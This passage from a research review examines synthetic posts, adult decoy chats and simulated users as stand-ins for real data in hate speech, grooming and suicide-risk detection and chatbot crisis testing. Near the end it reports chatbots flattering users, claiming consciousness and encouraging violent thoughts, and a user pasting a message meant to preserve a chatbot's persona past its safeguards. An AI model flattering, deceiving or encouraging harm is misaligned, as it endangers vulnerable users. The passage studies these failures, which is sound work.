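| Gender | 0.635 | 0.687 | 0.678 |
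| Age | 0.545 | 0.589 | 0.620 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.582 | 0.578 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.601 | 0.589 |

Both kinds of addition helped every group. Random word edits beat every generative model for every group except age, and the result for age varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Most of Llama's shortfalls in the table are also small.

The differences were much larger on HateCheck. F1 for sentences about trans people rose from 0.101 to 0.485 with word edits but only to 0.203 with the Llama texts. For sentences about disabled people, it rose from 0.113 to 0.463 with word edits and to 0.232 with the Llama texts. Edited posts keep many of the writer's own words, probably including slurs, which may explain part of their advantage. Keeping those words also makes them poor replacements for the original posts, because someone could often recognise or find the original.

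The generated texts often were not about the group requested. Annotators agreed with the intended label for 93% of texts from one version of Llama, but only 53% were about the right group. One request for a hateful post about age produced an insult about white men. Such a text passes a label check because it is hateful, but it doesn't give the detector an example of abuse about age.

### Free generation with older models

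Tests of free generation with older models found larger losses than the rewriting experiments did. Casula and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Zhuoyan Li and others in which detectors trained on real text generally outperformed those trained only on generated text, especially on subjective tasks such as judging offence.

In *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) worked with six collections of toxic and harmless texts. For each collection, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 Curie, an early OpenAI model, on the toxic texts and another on the harmless ones. Each copy then wrote about 40,000 texts without further instructions. A detector trained on the real texts rejected any that didn't clearly fit the intended label. For one collection of tweets, the detector removed 96% of the supposedly toxic texts and left 1,521.

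They then trained detectors only on generated texts and tested them on real ones. These are the macro-F1 scores when each training set had equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts:

| Collection | Trained on real texts | Trained on generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hateful and offensive tweets | 0.926 | 0.757 |
| Stormfront, posts from a white supremacist forum | 0.844 | 0.403 |
| Patronising and condescending language | 0.815 | 0.734 |
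| Founta, abusive tweets | 0.851 | 0.831 |
| HatEval, tweets about immigrants and women | 0.821 | 0.825 |
| GermEval, toxic German comments | 0.569 | 0.610 |

The losses in the first three rows were statistically significant. The other three results don't show that generated text works equally well, because each comparison had only five test rounds and some scores varied widely. On the German comments, neither detector did much better than chance, so accuracy could not have fallen much.

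Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that restrictions on GPT-3's output caused much of the problem. The small number of usable texts must also have mattered, especially for the Davidson tweets. Both explanations imply that a more compliant model that produced more text could do better.

Adding more synthetic text may not help indefinitely, though. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compares synthetic and human-labelled examples across several languages and classification tasks. The two gave similar results with up to 100 training examples. Beyond that, classifiers trained on human-labelled examples kept improving, while those trained on synthetic examples levelled off. The tasks were not specific to abuse, but the pattern suggests that experiments with small training sets can overstate how well synthetic data would work at full scale.

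### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran the largest recent test of free generation for hate speech, *PersonaHate* (November 2026). They asked models to write as particular people, aiming for more varied abuse. They had GPT-4o infer a description of the likely author from each of 305,616 hateful posts on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and added 200,000 general descriptions from another source. They then chose 2,285 descriptions that differed as much as possible.

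Eight models then received the same 155,380 prompts. Each prompt presented the task as research for a novel and asked for a character's private views, positive or negative, about one of 34 groups. Six automated judges labelled the results, and a text counted as hateful if at least four agreed. Three people checked each of 400 texts, and their majority verdict matched the judges' 87% of the time.

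The models differed greatly in how often they gave a usable answer. Claude 3 Haiku did so for 12.3% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 for 99.2%. GPT-4o mini answered 70.5% of the prompts, but only 3.6% of its texts were hateful, compared with 18.7% of Llama 3.1's. Half the prompts asked for positive views, so neither model's share of hateful texts could have come close to 100%. The three commercial models wrote only about 5% of all the hateful texts. The rest came from small open models, so the hate in the dataset mostly reflects how those models write it.

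Zhang and colleagues selected 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, and trained several detectors on them. Their best detector of moderate size scored almost as well as an existing one trained on 13 hate speech datasets. But one of the four test collections, HateBenchSet, was machine-written, so the last column below averages only the three collections of real posts. All figures are F1 scores for the hateful class.

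| Detector | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | HateBenchSet | Average of four | Average of three real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 13 existing datasets | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.688 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| Trained only on PersonaHate | 0.713 | 0.788 | 0.709 | 0.889 | 0.775 | 0.737 |
| Trained on the 13, then on PersonaHate | 0.741 | 0.846 | 0.701 | 0.871 | 0.790 | 0.763 |

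The first two detectors differ by 0.010 across all four collections but by 0.034 on real posts. Almost all of the gap on real posts comes from the Davidson tweets, and on Measuring Hate Speech the synthetic data did slightly better. In the third row, adding PersonaHate to the existing detector raised its overall average, but the whole improvement came from the machine-written test, and the average on real posts fell slightly.

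This comparison can't isolate the effect of synthetic data, because the first two detectors are built on different language models. Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary version of RoBERTa, a close relative of the model behind the existing detector, on PersonaHate. It averaged 0.704 on the three real collections, 0.067 below the existing detector. But the existing detector had the advantage of using a version of RoBERTa adapted to tweets, and its 13 training sets may also have included posts from the test collections.

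The results for particular groups are encouraging but have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues picked 12 groups for which a very small model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, detected hate poorly. Its F1 score for people with physical disabilities was 0.098. Training on about 2,000 synthetic texts about that group raised the score to 0.570, and training on the full dataset raised it to 0.755. All 12 groups improved in this way. But the test was again HateBenchSet, so these figures show that the detector learned to recognise machine-written abuse of disabled people, and are weaker evidence that it would recognise the abuse they receive online.

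Free generation can also bring a dataset up to date. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing detector on topics such as Covid masks, the 2021 Capitol riot and the war in Ukraine. Training it on just 540 labelled texts that they generated raised its F1 from 0.611 to 0.727, and from 0.425 to 0.615 for hate about age. However, the generating models' training data probably covered most of these events, so the method would help less with a slur that appeared last week.

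The gap therefore seems to have narrowed for average scores on hate speech, but it remains on some collections of real posts, and there is still little evidence for individual groups. Varied prompts and the use of many models may have contributed more to this progress than better models did. With the amount of training data fixed at 10,000 texts, detectors did better when the texts came from eight models instead of one and covered 34 groups instead of five.

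The generators in PersonaHate also date from 2024 and 2025. Later models might write more convincing abuse, but some refuse to write any, as three of the nine did when Becker and colleagues asked for hate speech. Zhang and colleagues say that PersonaHate should not replace collections of human-written hate speech. The dataset also draws on some real records. More than half of its personas each describe the apparent author of a particular 4chan post, and anyone sharing the dataset would need to check how closely those descriptions match real people.

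### Cyberbullying conversations

A bullying conversation is harder to imitate than a hateful post, because the abuse depends on who says what and how others respond. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared group chats written by three models with ten chats in which teenagers played bullies, victims and their supporters. The models received the same four scenarios as the teenagers, such as classmates mocking a boy who invites them to his ballet performance.

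GPT-4o softened the bullying. Reviewers found bullying in only two-thirds of 24 excerpts from its chats, but in every excerpt from the teenagers and the other two models. Grok-2 exaggerated the bullying. Its bullies used 37.6 swear words per 100 words, compared with 8.7 for the teenagers. Llama 3.3 came closest to the teenagers, with 8.9. Models therefore don't always soften abuse, and a developer who avoids a cautious model may get exaggerated abuse instead.

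Even Llama 3.3 didn't reproduce how the participants behaved towards one another. In the teenagers' chats, 5.4% of messages from the victim's supporters contained humour, but the models' supporters almost never joked and mostly defended the victim. In Grok-2's chats, 99% of the supporters' messages were defences or apologies, compared with 25% in the teenagers'. Hostility in the teenagers' chats peaked near the start and in the middle, and none of the models matched both its level and its pattern. A detector trained on the models' chats could learn to rely on a clear difference between bullies and defenders, and then have trouble classifying a friend of the victim who laughs along.

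These teenagers were acting, so the comparison can't show how far either kind of chat differs from real bullying. Kazemi and colleagues didn't train a detector in this study, but they cite their 2025 work, which found that detectors trained on synthetic chats could perform almost as well as those trained on authentic ones. Both findings can be true because, as with the hate speech detectors that did well on softened posts, a detector may need only a few obvious signals to score well on an average test.

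### Posts about suicide

Researchers who study suicidal thoughts have mostly used synthetic posts to fill gaps in real collections. Kazemi and colleagues describe how Ghanadian and others (2024) took social factors linked to suicide from the psychological literature and asked models to write posts reflecting them. They added these posts to a real collection that covered only 733 users, according to *Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2025). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding synthetic posts on chosen topics was effective.

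Adding synthetic posts could be useful when a small collection has none about certain circumstances, such as debt or bereavement. But this wouldn't show that synthetic posts could replace real ones, because a detector trained on both can still learn from the real posts how people express distress.

The hardest posts to detect are those that never mention suicide. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes DeepSuiMind, a dataset of posts generated by language models that imply suicidal thoughts without stating them. People checked some of the posts. The dataset addresses the tendency of generated messages to state the problem in the opening line. However, its hints were generated by language models, and people in distress may give different ones.

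Most of this work also treats posts one at a time. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that suicidal thoughts often become apparent through changes in someone's language over time. A detector trained only on single posts, however convincing, would not learn to notice such changes, such as when someone has stopped writing about their plans.

### Safety filters for chatbots

Companies also train filters, often called guardrails, that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. These filters need examples of harmful requests, and a new product may have no real ones. *BARRED* (2026) reports that developers have usually mixed synthetic examples with curated safety datasets. It proposes the harder task of training a filter from only a written policy and a few unlabelled examples, and generating the rest of the data. The two main obstacles it identifies are making the generated data varied and keeping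 it faithful to the policy. These closely match the problems of lost groups and changed labels in hate speech data.

Refusals are a problem here too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, warns that generated abuse often reflects the safety constraints of the model that wrote it, including a tendency to avoid some categories of harm. A filter trained on that output could be weakest on the categories the generator treats as most dangerous. *UniGuard* (2026) avoided refusals by using an uncensored version of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to turn existing examples into longer conversations and records of AI agents at work. That should fill in missing categories, but the Mistral results suggest that a model can soften what it writes even when it doesn't refuse.

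Mixing real and synthetic examples creates another risk if most of the harmless examples are real and most of the harmful ones are synthetic. *Fence* (2026) includes instructions for a model that is shown one real, safe text and one synthetic, harmful text and must pick out the synthetic one. The instructions list giveaways unrelated to harm, such as generic wording, missing technical detail and unnatural coherence. A filter trained on data with the same split could learn these giveaways. It would then score well on a test with that split but let through a harmful request that a person had typed carelessly. Developers can check for this by adding machine-written harmless requests and human-written harmful ones to the test. If the filter flags the harmless requests and misses the harmful ones, it has learned to detect synthetic text.

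## Adult decoys in place of child victims

Grooming is the process by which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them sexually. Most software for detecting grooming in online chats was trained on conversations between offenders and decoys, who are adults posing as children. Unlike paraphrased or generated posts, these chats contain a real offender's messages.

### Why detectors learned from decoys

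Most of these chats come from Perverted Justice, an American group whose volunteers posed as children online and passed evidence to the police. It published the transcripts after courts convicted the offenders. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) analysed 502 of them and described the group's website as the only known public source of such chats. The website has since closed, but the Forensic Linguistic Databank's *Perverted Justice Chatlogs* preserves 614 transcripts.

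Victims' chats are mostly in police files. They describe the abuse of an identifiable child and may include images that are illegal to share, so researchers need an agreement with the police to read the chats and can't publish them.

*Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on grooming up to December 2025. Going by its citations, 27 of the 40 or so computational studies used at least one of three collections that contain decoy chats. One of these, PAN 2012, combines Perverted Justice transcripts with ordinary chats from other sites. It has 2,016 predatory conversations and 64,911 ordinary ones. Since the two kinds come largely from different sites, a detector could score well partly by learning to tell the sites apart.

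### Volunteers, police and victims compared

Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, tested whether decoy chats resemble chats with real victims. They collected 60 US transcripts of convicted offenders' chats, 20 each with volunteers, undercover police and real victims. The volunteers' chats came from Perverted Justice and the rest from local, state and federal agencies. Annotators marked which of 14 grooming tactics and related subjects appeared in each chat.

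| | Volunteers | Police | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in lines | 1,425 | 257 | 523 |
| Chats that mention the age difference | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| Chats that discuss sexual history | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Chats that discuss phone calls | 75% | 25% | 55% |

Psychologists had predicted that stings would be shorter than real cases, because decoys want evidence quickly. The police chats were half as long as the victims' chats, but the volunteers' chats were nearly three times as long as the victims'. Any subject is more likely to come up in a long chat, which may explain some of the volunteers' high percentages. Length can't explain the result for age, because the age difference came up far more often in the police chats than in the longer victims' chats.

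Ringenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, decoys are collecting evidence. A prosecutor has to show that the offender knew he was talking to someone under age, so a decoy has good reason to get the age on record. In a doctoral dissertation, *The DVL in the Details*, Ringenberg adds that decoys may not start sexual conversations or suggest meeting, so they tend to respond positively when the offender does, even where the exchange would normally be awkward. Second, decoys meet strangers, while victims often already know the offender and have no need to exchange ages. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

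The 35% for victims represents seven of only 20 chats. If those chats were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. Even the top of that range is far below the volunteers' 95%. The researchers tested 14 tactics and report no correction for running so many tests. With a strict correction, the result for age would still be statistically significant, but the result for sexual history would not.

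Police transcripts rarely included the whole interaction, because officers stopped once they had enough evidence or moved to another app. Some subjects may have come up in the missing parts, and the full interactions probably averaged more than 257 lines. One person labelled 51 of the 60 transcripts alone, so nobody checked most of the judgements behind the percentages.

### What a detector could wrongly learn

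Suppose a detector flagged every chat that mentioned an age difference. In this sample, it would catch 19 of the 20 volunteers' chats but only seven of the 20 victims'. A developer who tested it only on volunteers' chats would report a recall of 0.95, unaware that recall on victims' chats was 0.35. Real detectors combine many signals, so the gap would probably be smaller, but any signal that decoys produce more often than children do would inflate the reported recall in the same way.

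If Ringenberg and colleagues are right about the cause, the detector would be worst at finding children groomed by someone they already knew, such as a coach or a neighbour.

The offenders may be unrepresentative too. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) argues that the Perverted Justice collection contains very few offenders who spend a long time building trust. A detector trained on it might recognise grooming only once the conversation had become sexual, when a warning is less useful. But some offenders also move quickly to sexual topics with real children. In a British case described below, an offender used 17 false identities, and with 14 of them raised sexual topics within the first 20 lines of a conversation.

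### Whether real victims face more coercion

In *Deceptive Identity Performance*, Chiang and Grant (2018) studied one convicted man's chats with his victims. A police force gave them about 2,500 of his chat logs, and they randomly chose 20, each with a different victim, from those longer than 100 lines. They labelled what each line was meant to achieve. The offender openly pressured victims in more than half of the chats and used extortion, usually threatening to share images of the victim, in fewer than half.

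Their earlier study of Perverted Justice chats had found neither open pressure nor extortion. Chiang and Grant think the difference arises because real children distrust and reject offenders, who then try to force them. In Aston University's announcement, *Online paedophile tactics exposed in forensic linguistic study* (2018), Chiang said that some victims' resistance had provoked more coercion. *Generating A Crowdsourced Conversation Dataset to Combat Cybergrooming* (2024) makes the similar criticism that volunteers want to draw offenders in, so their transcripts lack the resistance that a teenager might show. Extortion may also be absent because the offenders never received images that they could threaten to share.

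Chiang and Grant conclude from their results that decoy chats may not be a good proxy for real ones, at least for some research questions. But Ringenberg and colleagues found no significant difference in coercion among chats with volunteers, police and victims.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Chiang and Grant counted extortion separately, whereas Ringenberg and colleagues used a broader category of coercion, so two groups of chats could contain equal amounts of coercion but very different amounts of extortion. The comparison of 60 transcripts could also easily have missed a real difference. If eight of the 20 victims' chats and three of the 20 volunteers' chats had contained coercion, the gap would not have been statistically significant.

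Chiang and Grant's evidence has the opposite weakness, since one man's habits can't show how common extortion is. They accept that he may have been unusual, but point out that other studies of Perverted Justice chats, some much larger, also report no extortion. The evidence that decoy chats contain little extortion is therefore better than the evidence about how many victims experience it. The first point matters more to a developer, because a detector trained only on decoy chats would have few or no examples of extortion to learn from.

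An and colleagues also cite research that compared offenders' conversations with real adolescents and with adult impersonators, including undercover officers. In that research, offenders assessed risk, arranged meetings and controlled the conversation differently with the two groups. Offenders seem to adapt to the person they are talking to, so replacing the child also changes what the offender writes.

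### Chats donated by real teenagers

Researchers can also ask teenagers for their own messages. *Instagram Data Donation* (Razi, AlSoubai and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that collected young people's Instagram data to study online risks. Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets*, a short project page, compares these conversations with the Perverted Justice chats. The adult decoys' language was very similar to the offenders' and very different from that of real teenagers.

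The obvious explanation is that adults write like adults even when they pretend to be 13, but other differences between the two collections could also contribute. The page gives no figures. The decoy chats date from 2003 to 2016, and teenagers on Instagram would write differently from teenagers in an old chat room. The donated conversations also cover sexually risky exchanges in general, not only grooming by adults. A fairer test would compare teenagers and decoys from the same years on the same platform.

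*From Vulnerable to Resilient* (2026), a study of how parents and teenagers would respond to grooming, used GPT-4o to modernise the dated language in excerpts from the decoy chats. The result is a synthetic version of chats that were already a substitute for conversations with real victims. New slang may make a scenario more believable to a teenager, but it doesn't supply the behaviour that the volunteers left out.

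Developers can sometimes train detectors on real, donated messages instead of using decoys. Drexel University reports that a program trained on young people's private messages was 89% accurate at detecting sexually unsafe conversations among teenagers on Instagram. We can't tell from that figure alone how many unsafe conversations the program missed, and the program's task was broader than detecting grooming.

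### Detectors tested on victims' chats

Two recent studies used chats with volunteers, police and real victims. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, trained language models to sort passages of four messages into three levels of risk. The correct level depended on how many of 12 grooming tactics people had marked in the passage. The researchers trained a separate model for each group and tested it on chats from the same group. These are the F1 scores for one of the three types of model they tried:

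| Level of risk | Volunteers | Police | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, the lowest level | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Significant | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Severe | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The volunteers' chats were the hardest to classify. Bihani and Rayz attribute many errors to slang, misspellings and other words outside the models' vocabulary, which made up 31% of the words in volunteers' chats and 21% in victims' chats. These words can't fully explain the errors, because the models scored slightly higher overall on police chats than on victims' chats, even though police chats had more of them.

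Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, used a model to estimate the number of tactics in passages of three messages. Overall errors were similar for all three groups, but for severe passages the model did worst on victims' chats, with a typical error of about 3.0 tactics, compared with 2.8 for volunteers and 2.6 for police. The two studies don't show that victims' chats are consistently harder or easier. In both, the models often failed when an offender's intentions were implied and the language was not openly sexual.

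Both studies trained and tested each model on chats from the same group, so neither measured how well a detector trained on decoys works on real victims' chats. All the passages also came from conversations with offenders, so the scores don't show whether the models could tell grooming from harmless chat, as a platform would need them to.

A direct test would train one detector on volunteers' chats and another on victims' chats, then compare their scores on a test set of other victims' chats and ordinary conversations between teenagers. A collection of 20 victims' chats is too small for this test.

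### Other public data and generated dialogues

In *Luring as a Proxy*, Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach (2026) trained 12 grooming detectors without grooming transcripts, using other kinds of manipulative text, including threats, phishing emails and attempts at persuasion. They tested each detector on 500 Perverted Justice chats and 500 ordinary conversations. They split every conversation into overlapping pieces and tried several rules for combining the results. The table shows accuracy for four detectors under two of those rules.

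| Training data | Majority of pieces decides | Highest-scoring piece decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Persuasive conversations | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Synthetic conversations about mental manipulation | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic persuasive conversations | 0.39 | 0.02 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so the detector that scored 0.02 separated the two kinds of conversation almost perfectly but swapped their labels. It had probably learned a difference unrelated to manipulation, such as writing style, because some of the ordinary test conversations were synthetic, while people had typed the grooming chats. The best detectors may have benefited from the same difference, so an accuracy of 0.99 is weak evidence that training on threats teaches a model to recognise grooming. Because the test used volunteers' chats, it also doesn't measure how well any of these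 detectors would work on a victim's chats.

Fan and colleagues are wary of having models write grooming conversations because someone could misuse the harmful content. They suggest generating everyday conversations with subtler signs of manipulation instead. In *StagePilot*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated grooming dialogues using two chatbots and a system trained on decoy transcripts, as a step towards prevention training for teenagers. These dialogues probably have the same gaps as the decoy chats. If the dialogues contain little resistance or blackmail, a teenager who learned from them would be less prepared for an offender who responds to a refusal with threats.

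## Simulated users in place of people in distress

Developers need to know how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis before such a person relies on it. Recruiting suicidal people to find out would be unethical, so researchers often have a second language model, called a simulated user, play the person.

### How a simulated-user test works

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. They built it at Spring Health, a US mental health company. The test has three steps:

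1. A language model receives a persona and chats with the tested chatbot for up to 30 turns. There are 100 personas, with details such as age, money worries, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and how openly the person talks about them. Each persona has two conversations.
2. A judge model reads each conversation and answers up to 35 multiple-choice questions about what the chatbot did wrong. Most are yes-or-no questions.
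3. A program adds up the results in five areas: noticing possible risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human help, being supportive, and keeping to the limits of what an AI should do.

In each area, the judge starts with the most serious failures and stops at the first one it finds. A chatbot gets the top rating, "best practice", only if the judge finds no failure. Suppose a persona has lost his job, lives alone and mentions in his sixth message that he is tired of everything. If the chatbot offers sleep tips and never asks whether he is thinking of suicide, it fails in the second area. Its developer can see which question it failed.

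Clinicians chose the mix of personas: 30 at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The team then assigned the other traits at random and independently of one another. This makes the personas varied, but in real life such traits are related. For example, people who have been suicidal before are more likely to be at high risk now. So although clinicians checked the final list, the personas are not a representative sample of people in crisis.

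The first simulated users were unconvincing. They wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks. Belli and colleagues then told the model to match the persona's writing style and to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer. After this change, many simulated users ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

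### The case for simulation

No patient is harmed if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a simulated user. People could pretend to be in crisis instead, but Belli and colleagues note that this is expensive, is hard to do on a large scale and raises ethical questions of its own. Their automated test costs about $220 per chatbot.

Researchers can also share simulated conversations, whereas a crisis service could hardly publish its own records. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) reports that clinicians checked an earlier version of VERA-MH. The team published every conversation along with the clinicians' ratings, so anyone can recheck the ratings or run the same personas against newer chatbots.

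Simulation can produce rare situations on demand. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder, with six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. It ran each of the 30 combinations three times against each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and better with psychologically healthy simulated users who had the same six aims. A set of real conversations might not include some of these combinations at all, and it would rarely include such a well-matched comparison group.

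The tester also knows when a persona is at high risk, however little it reveals, and can see whether the chatbot noticed. When a real user says they are fine, a researcher reading the transcript can't check whether that is true.

These advantages are greatest when the aim is to find failures. A dangerous answer to a simulated user shows that the chatbot can give dangerous answers, whoever wrote the messages. Estimating how often it would give them to real people is much harder, because the simulated users would have to behave like real people.

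### What the clinicians checked

In the study Bentley reports, six Spring Health clinicians rated 90 conversations between 10 personas and three chatbots, with three clinicians rating each one. On an agreement scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the main judge model scored 0.81 with their majority verdict. Three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82, so a model can apply these rules about as consistently as a clinician.

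The judges were less reliable on the most serious failures. The clinicians' majority rating was the worst one, "high potential for harm", in 106 cases, and each of the four judges agreed in only 82 to 90 of them. These misses matter more than average agreement when the test is used to decide whether a chatbot is safe to release.

Agreement between the clinicians and the judges also can't show that the simulated conversations were realistic, because both groups read the same conversations and could agree about a chatbot's replies to an unrealistic user. The team therefore asked the clinicians to rate the simulated users' realism from 1 to 5, and excluded the answers of one clinician who had helped write the personas. The average was 3.4 for how realistically the users presented as people with mental health concerns and 2.9 for how realistically they communicated. The clinicians' main complaint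 was repetition.

The personas also didn't always come across as intended. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the persona's instructions 72% of the time, and 53 of the 59 mismatches were lower than intended. Clinicians also rated how openly the user talked about suicidal thoughts as low, moderate or high, and only 36.5% of these ratings matched the intended level. If the personas were spread evenly over the three levels, random ratings would match about 33% of the time.

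This weakens the argument that the tester knows the truth about the persona. A developer may believe that a chatbot has passed a test with guarded users when the simulated users were quite open. The same problem arises when a rewritten post no longer fits its label. People who barely hint at suicide are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so the test may be missing the cases that matter most.

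Spring Health has since given simulated users a memory of what they have already said, which seems to reduce repetition, and has increased the number of personas from 10 to 100. The clinicians' results don't cover these changes. All the authors work for Spring Health and hold shares in it, and all the raters worked there too, so an outside team could find lower agreement.

Weilnhammer and colleagues got much better ratings for realism, with 27 clinicians giving an average of 4.15 out of 5 and calling only 1% of 488 exchanges clearly artificial. The clinicians rated individual exchanges, however, and repetition is easier to notice over a whole conversation. The simulated users were also told to provoke unsafe answers, and a conversation ended once they succeeded. Each message may be believable even though few real users would push so persistently.

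Belli and colleagues themselves advise caution about realism ratings. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually more direct with chatbots. A better check is to compare simulated users with real chatbot users.

### Measured differences from real users

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with about 1,000 real chatbot conversations. They summarised what each person was trying to do, such as write a CV, then had seven kinds of simulated user attempt the same task. Three models each played two of these, one described only as "a human user" and one given a persona suited to the task. The seventh, UserLM, was a model that other researchers had trained on real users' messages.

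In the table, the error rate comes from a grammar checker. The last column measures how much each simulator's pattern of revealing personal details differed from that of real users, so lower is better.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Words per conversation | Error rate | Difference in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.2 | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, "a human user" | 418 | 2.1 | 49.6 |
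| GPT-4o mini, persona | 524 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, "a human user" | 659 | 9.9 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 6.5 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, "a human user" | 309 | 2.0 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, persona | 412 | 2.0 | 89.0 |

Every prompt-based simulator wrote at least twice as much as real users. These simulators also revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more. Liu and colleagues conclude that testing with such simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are, because a talkative, satisfied user is easier to help.

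Adding a persona made all three models wordier and less realistic in what they revealed. This is a concern for tests of distress, which depend on detailed personas. A model told to play a depressed person may keep returning to the depression, as happened in the synthetic counselling conversations described earlier.

The effect on a crisis test could be serious. In Bentley's study, the most common serious failure was that the chatbot never established whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe, which accounted for 53% of the clinicians' ratings in that area. A chatbot that doesn't ask may do reasonably well with a user who volunteers everything, but it would do worse with one who types a few words and waits.

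However, only 62 of the real conversations were about mental health, and they came from collections that may not reflect how people use chatbots now. VERA-MH also includes instructions for how its simulated users should write, which may correct some of these faults. The gap sizes in the table therefore can't be applied directly to VERA-MH.

The instructions given to simulated users also affect whether a chatbot looks safer or more dangerous than it is. Cooperative simulated users probably make it look too safe. Weilnhammer and colleagues instruct theirs to try to provoke failures, which probably makes the chatbot look too dangerous.

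UserLM was closest to real users on most measures, though it had some advantage because part of its training data came from one of the collections used in the comparison. Training a simulator on real messages may still be the most promising way to make it realistic. But a simulator of people in distress would then have to be trained on real crisis conversations, and its text could leak information about those conversations, as the synthetic film reviews did about the real ones.

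### Real and synthetic trauma therapy

Prolonged Exposure is a therapy in which patients describe a traumatic memory in detail while the therapist keeps track of their distress. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (2025) compares real sessions with artificial ones in which both sides of the conversation are synthetic. A later paper from the same group, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026), summarises the results. The real and artificial sessions had almost the same readability scores, 89.2 and 88.1, and similar turn-taking. But they differed significantly in how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress, and in how the session was structured.

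The researchers also read some of the artificial sessions and marked departures from the treatment's guidelines, and a licensed psychotherapist reviewed their notes. They found lapses that automated scores had missed, such as a speaker drifting out of role or the therapist moving to reflection too early. They can't tell from these examples how common such lapses are, because they didn't measure how well different readers agreed.

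Safety training may be one cause. BN and colleagues gave four models 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models almost always acknowledged the patient's feelings, scoring at least 0.91 out of 1. But in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 on whether their responses suited the therapy. They calmed patients who were supposed to stay with the memory, or brought up crisis hotlines during a controlled exercise.

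If models like these write the therapist's lines in a synthetic session, they may remove the difficult moments that make the treatment work, much as they made hateful posts polite. A VERA-MH test simulates only the patient, so these results don't measure the test's accuracy. But they suggest that a fluent conversation can get the timing of distress wrong, and that this error could easily go undetected in a realism rating.

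### Logs from people who were harmed

Some researchers have obtained real conversations from people who say a chatbot harmed them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 such users, about 20,600 per person on average. Users or their relatives supplied the logs, some through an online survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation that removed identifiers before the researchers saw those logs.

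The team wrote 28 descriptions of what a message might contain, such as a user's delusional belief or a chatbot's claim to be conscious. A language model then labelled all the messages. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with human readers almost as well as they agreed with one another.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement. In 21%, the chatbot presented itself as conscious. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

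The researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often chatbots harm people. They also had no comparison group, so they can't rule out that sycophancy is nearly as common in conversations that harm nobody. The longer conversations don't prove that romantic messages kept people talking, because people who talk for longer may also become more attached.

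The logs are still valuable because they contain things that a persona's author might not think to include. In one, a user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into conversation after conversation and kept revising it. Few tests would reproduce this, because most start each conversation from scratch.

### Replaying real conversations

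*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) turns transcripts from 18 users into a test for other chatbots. It uses 589 extracts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot showed one of 16 behaviours linked to delusions. The tested model receives an extract up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A judge model scores the reply, and the test then moves to the user's next message in the original transcript.

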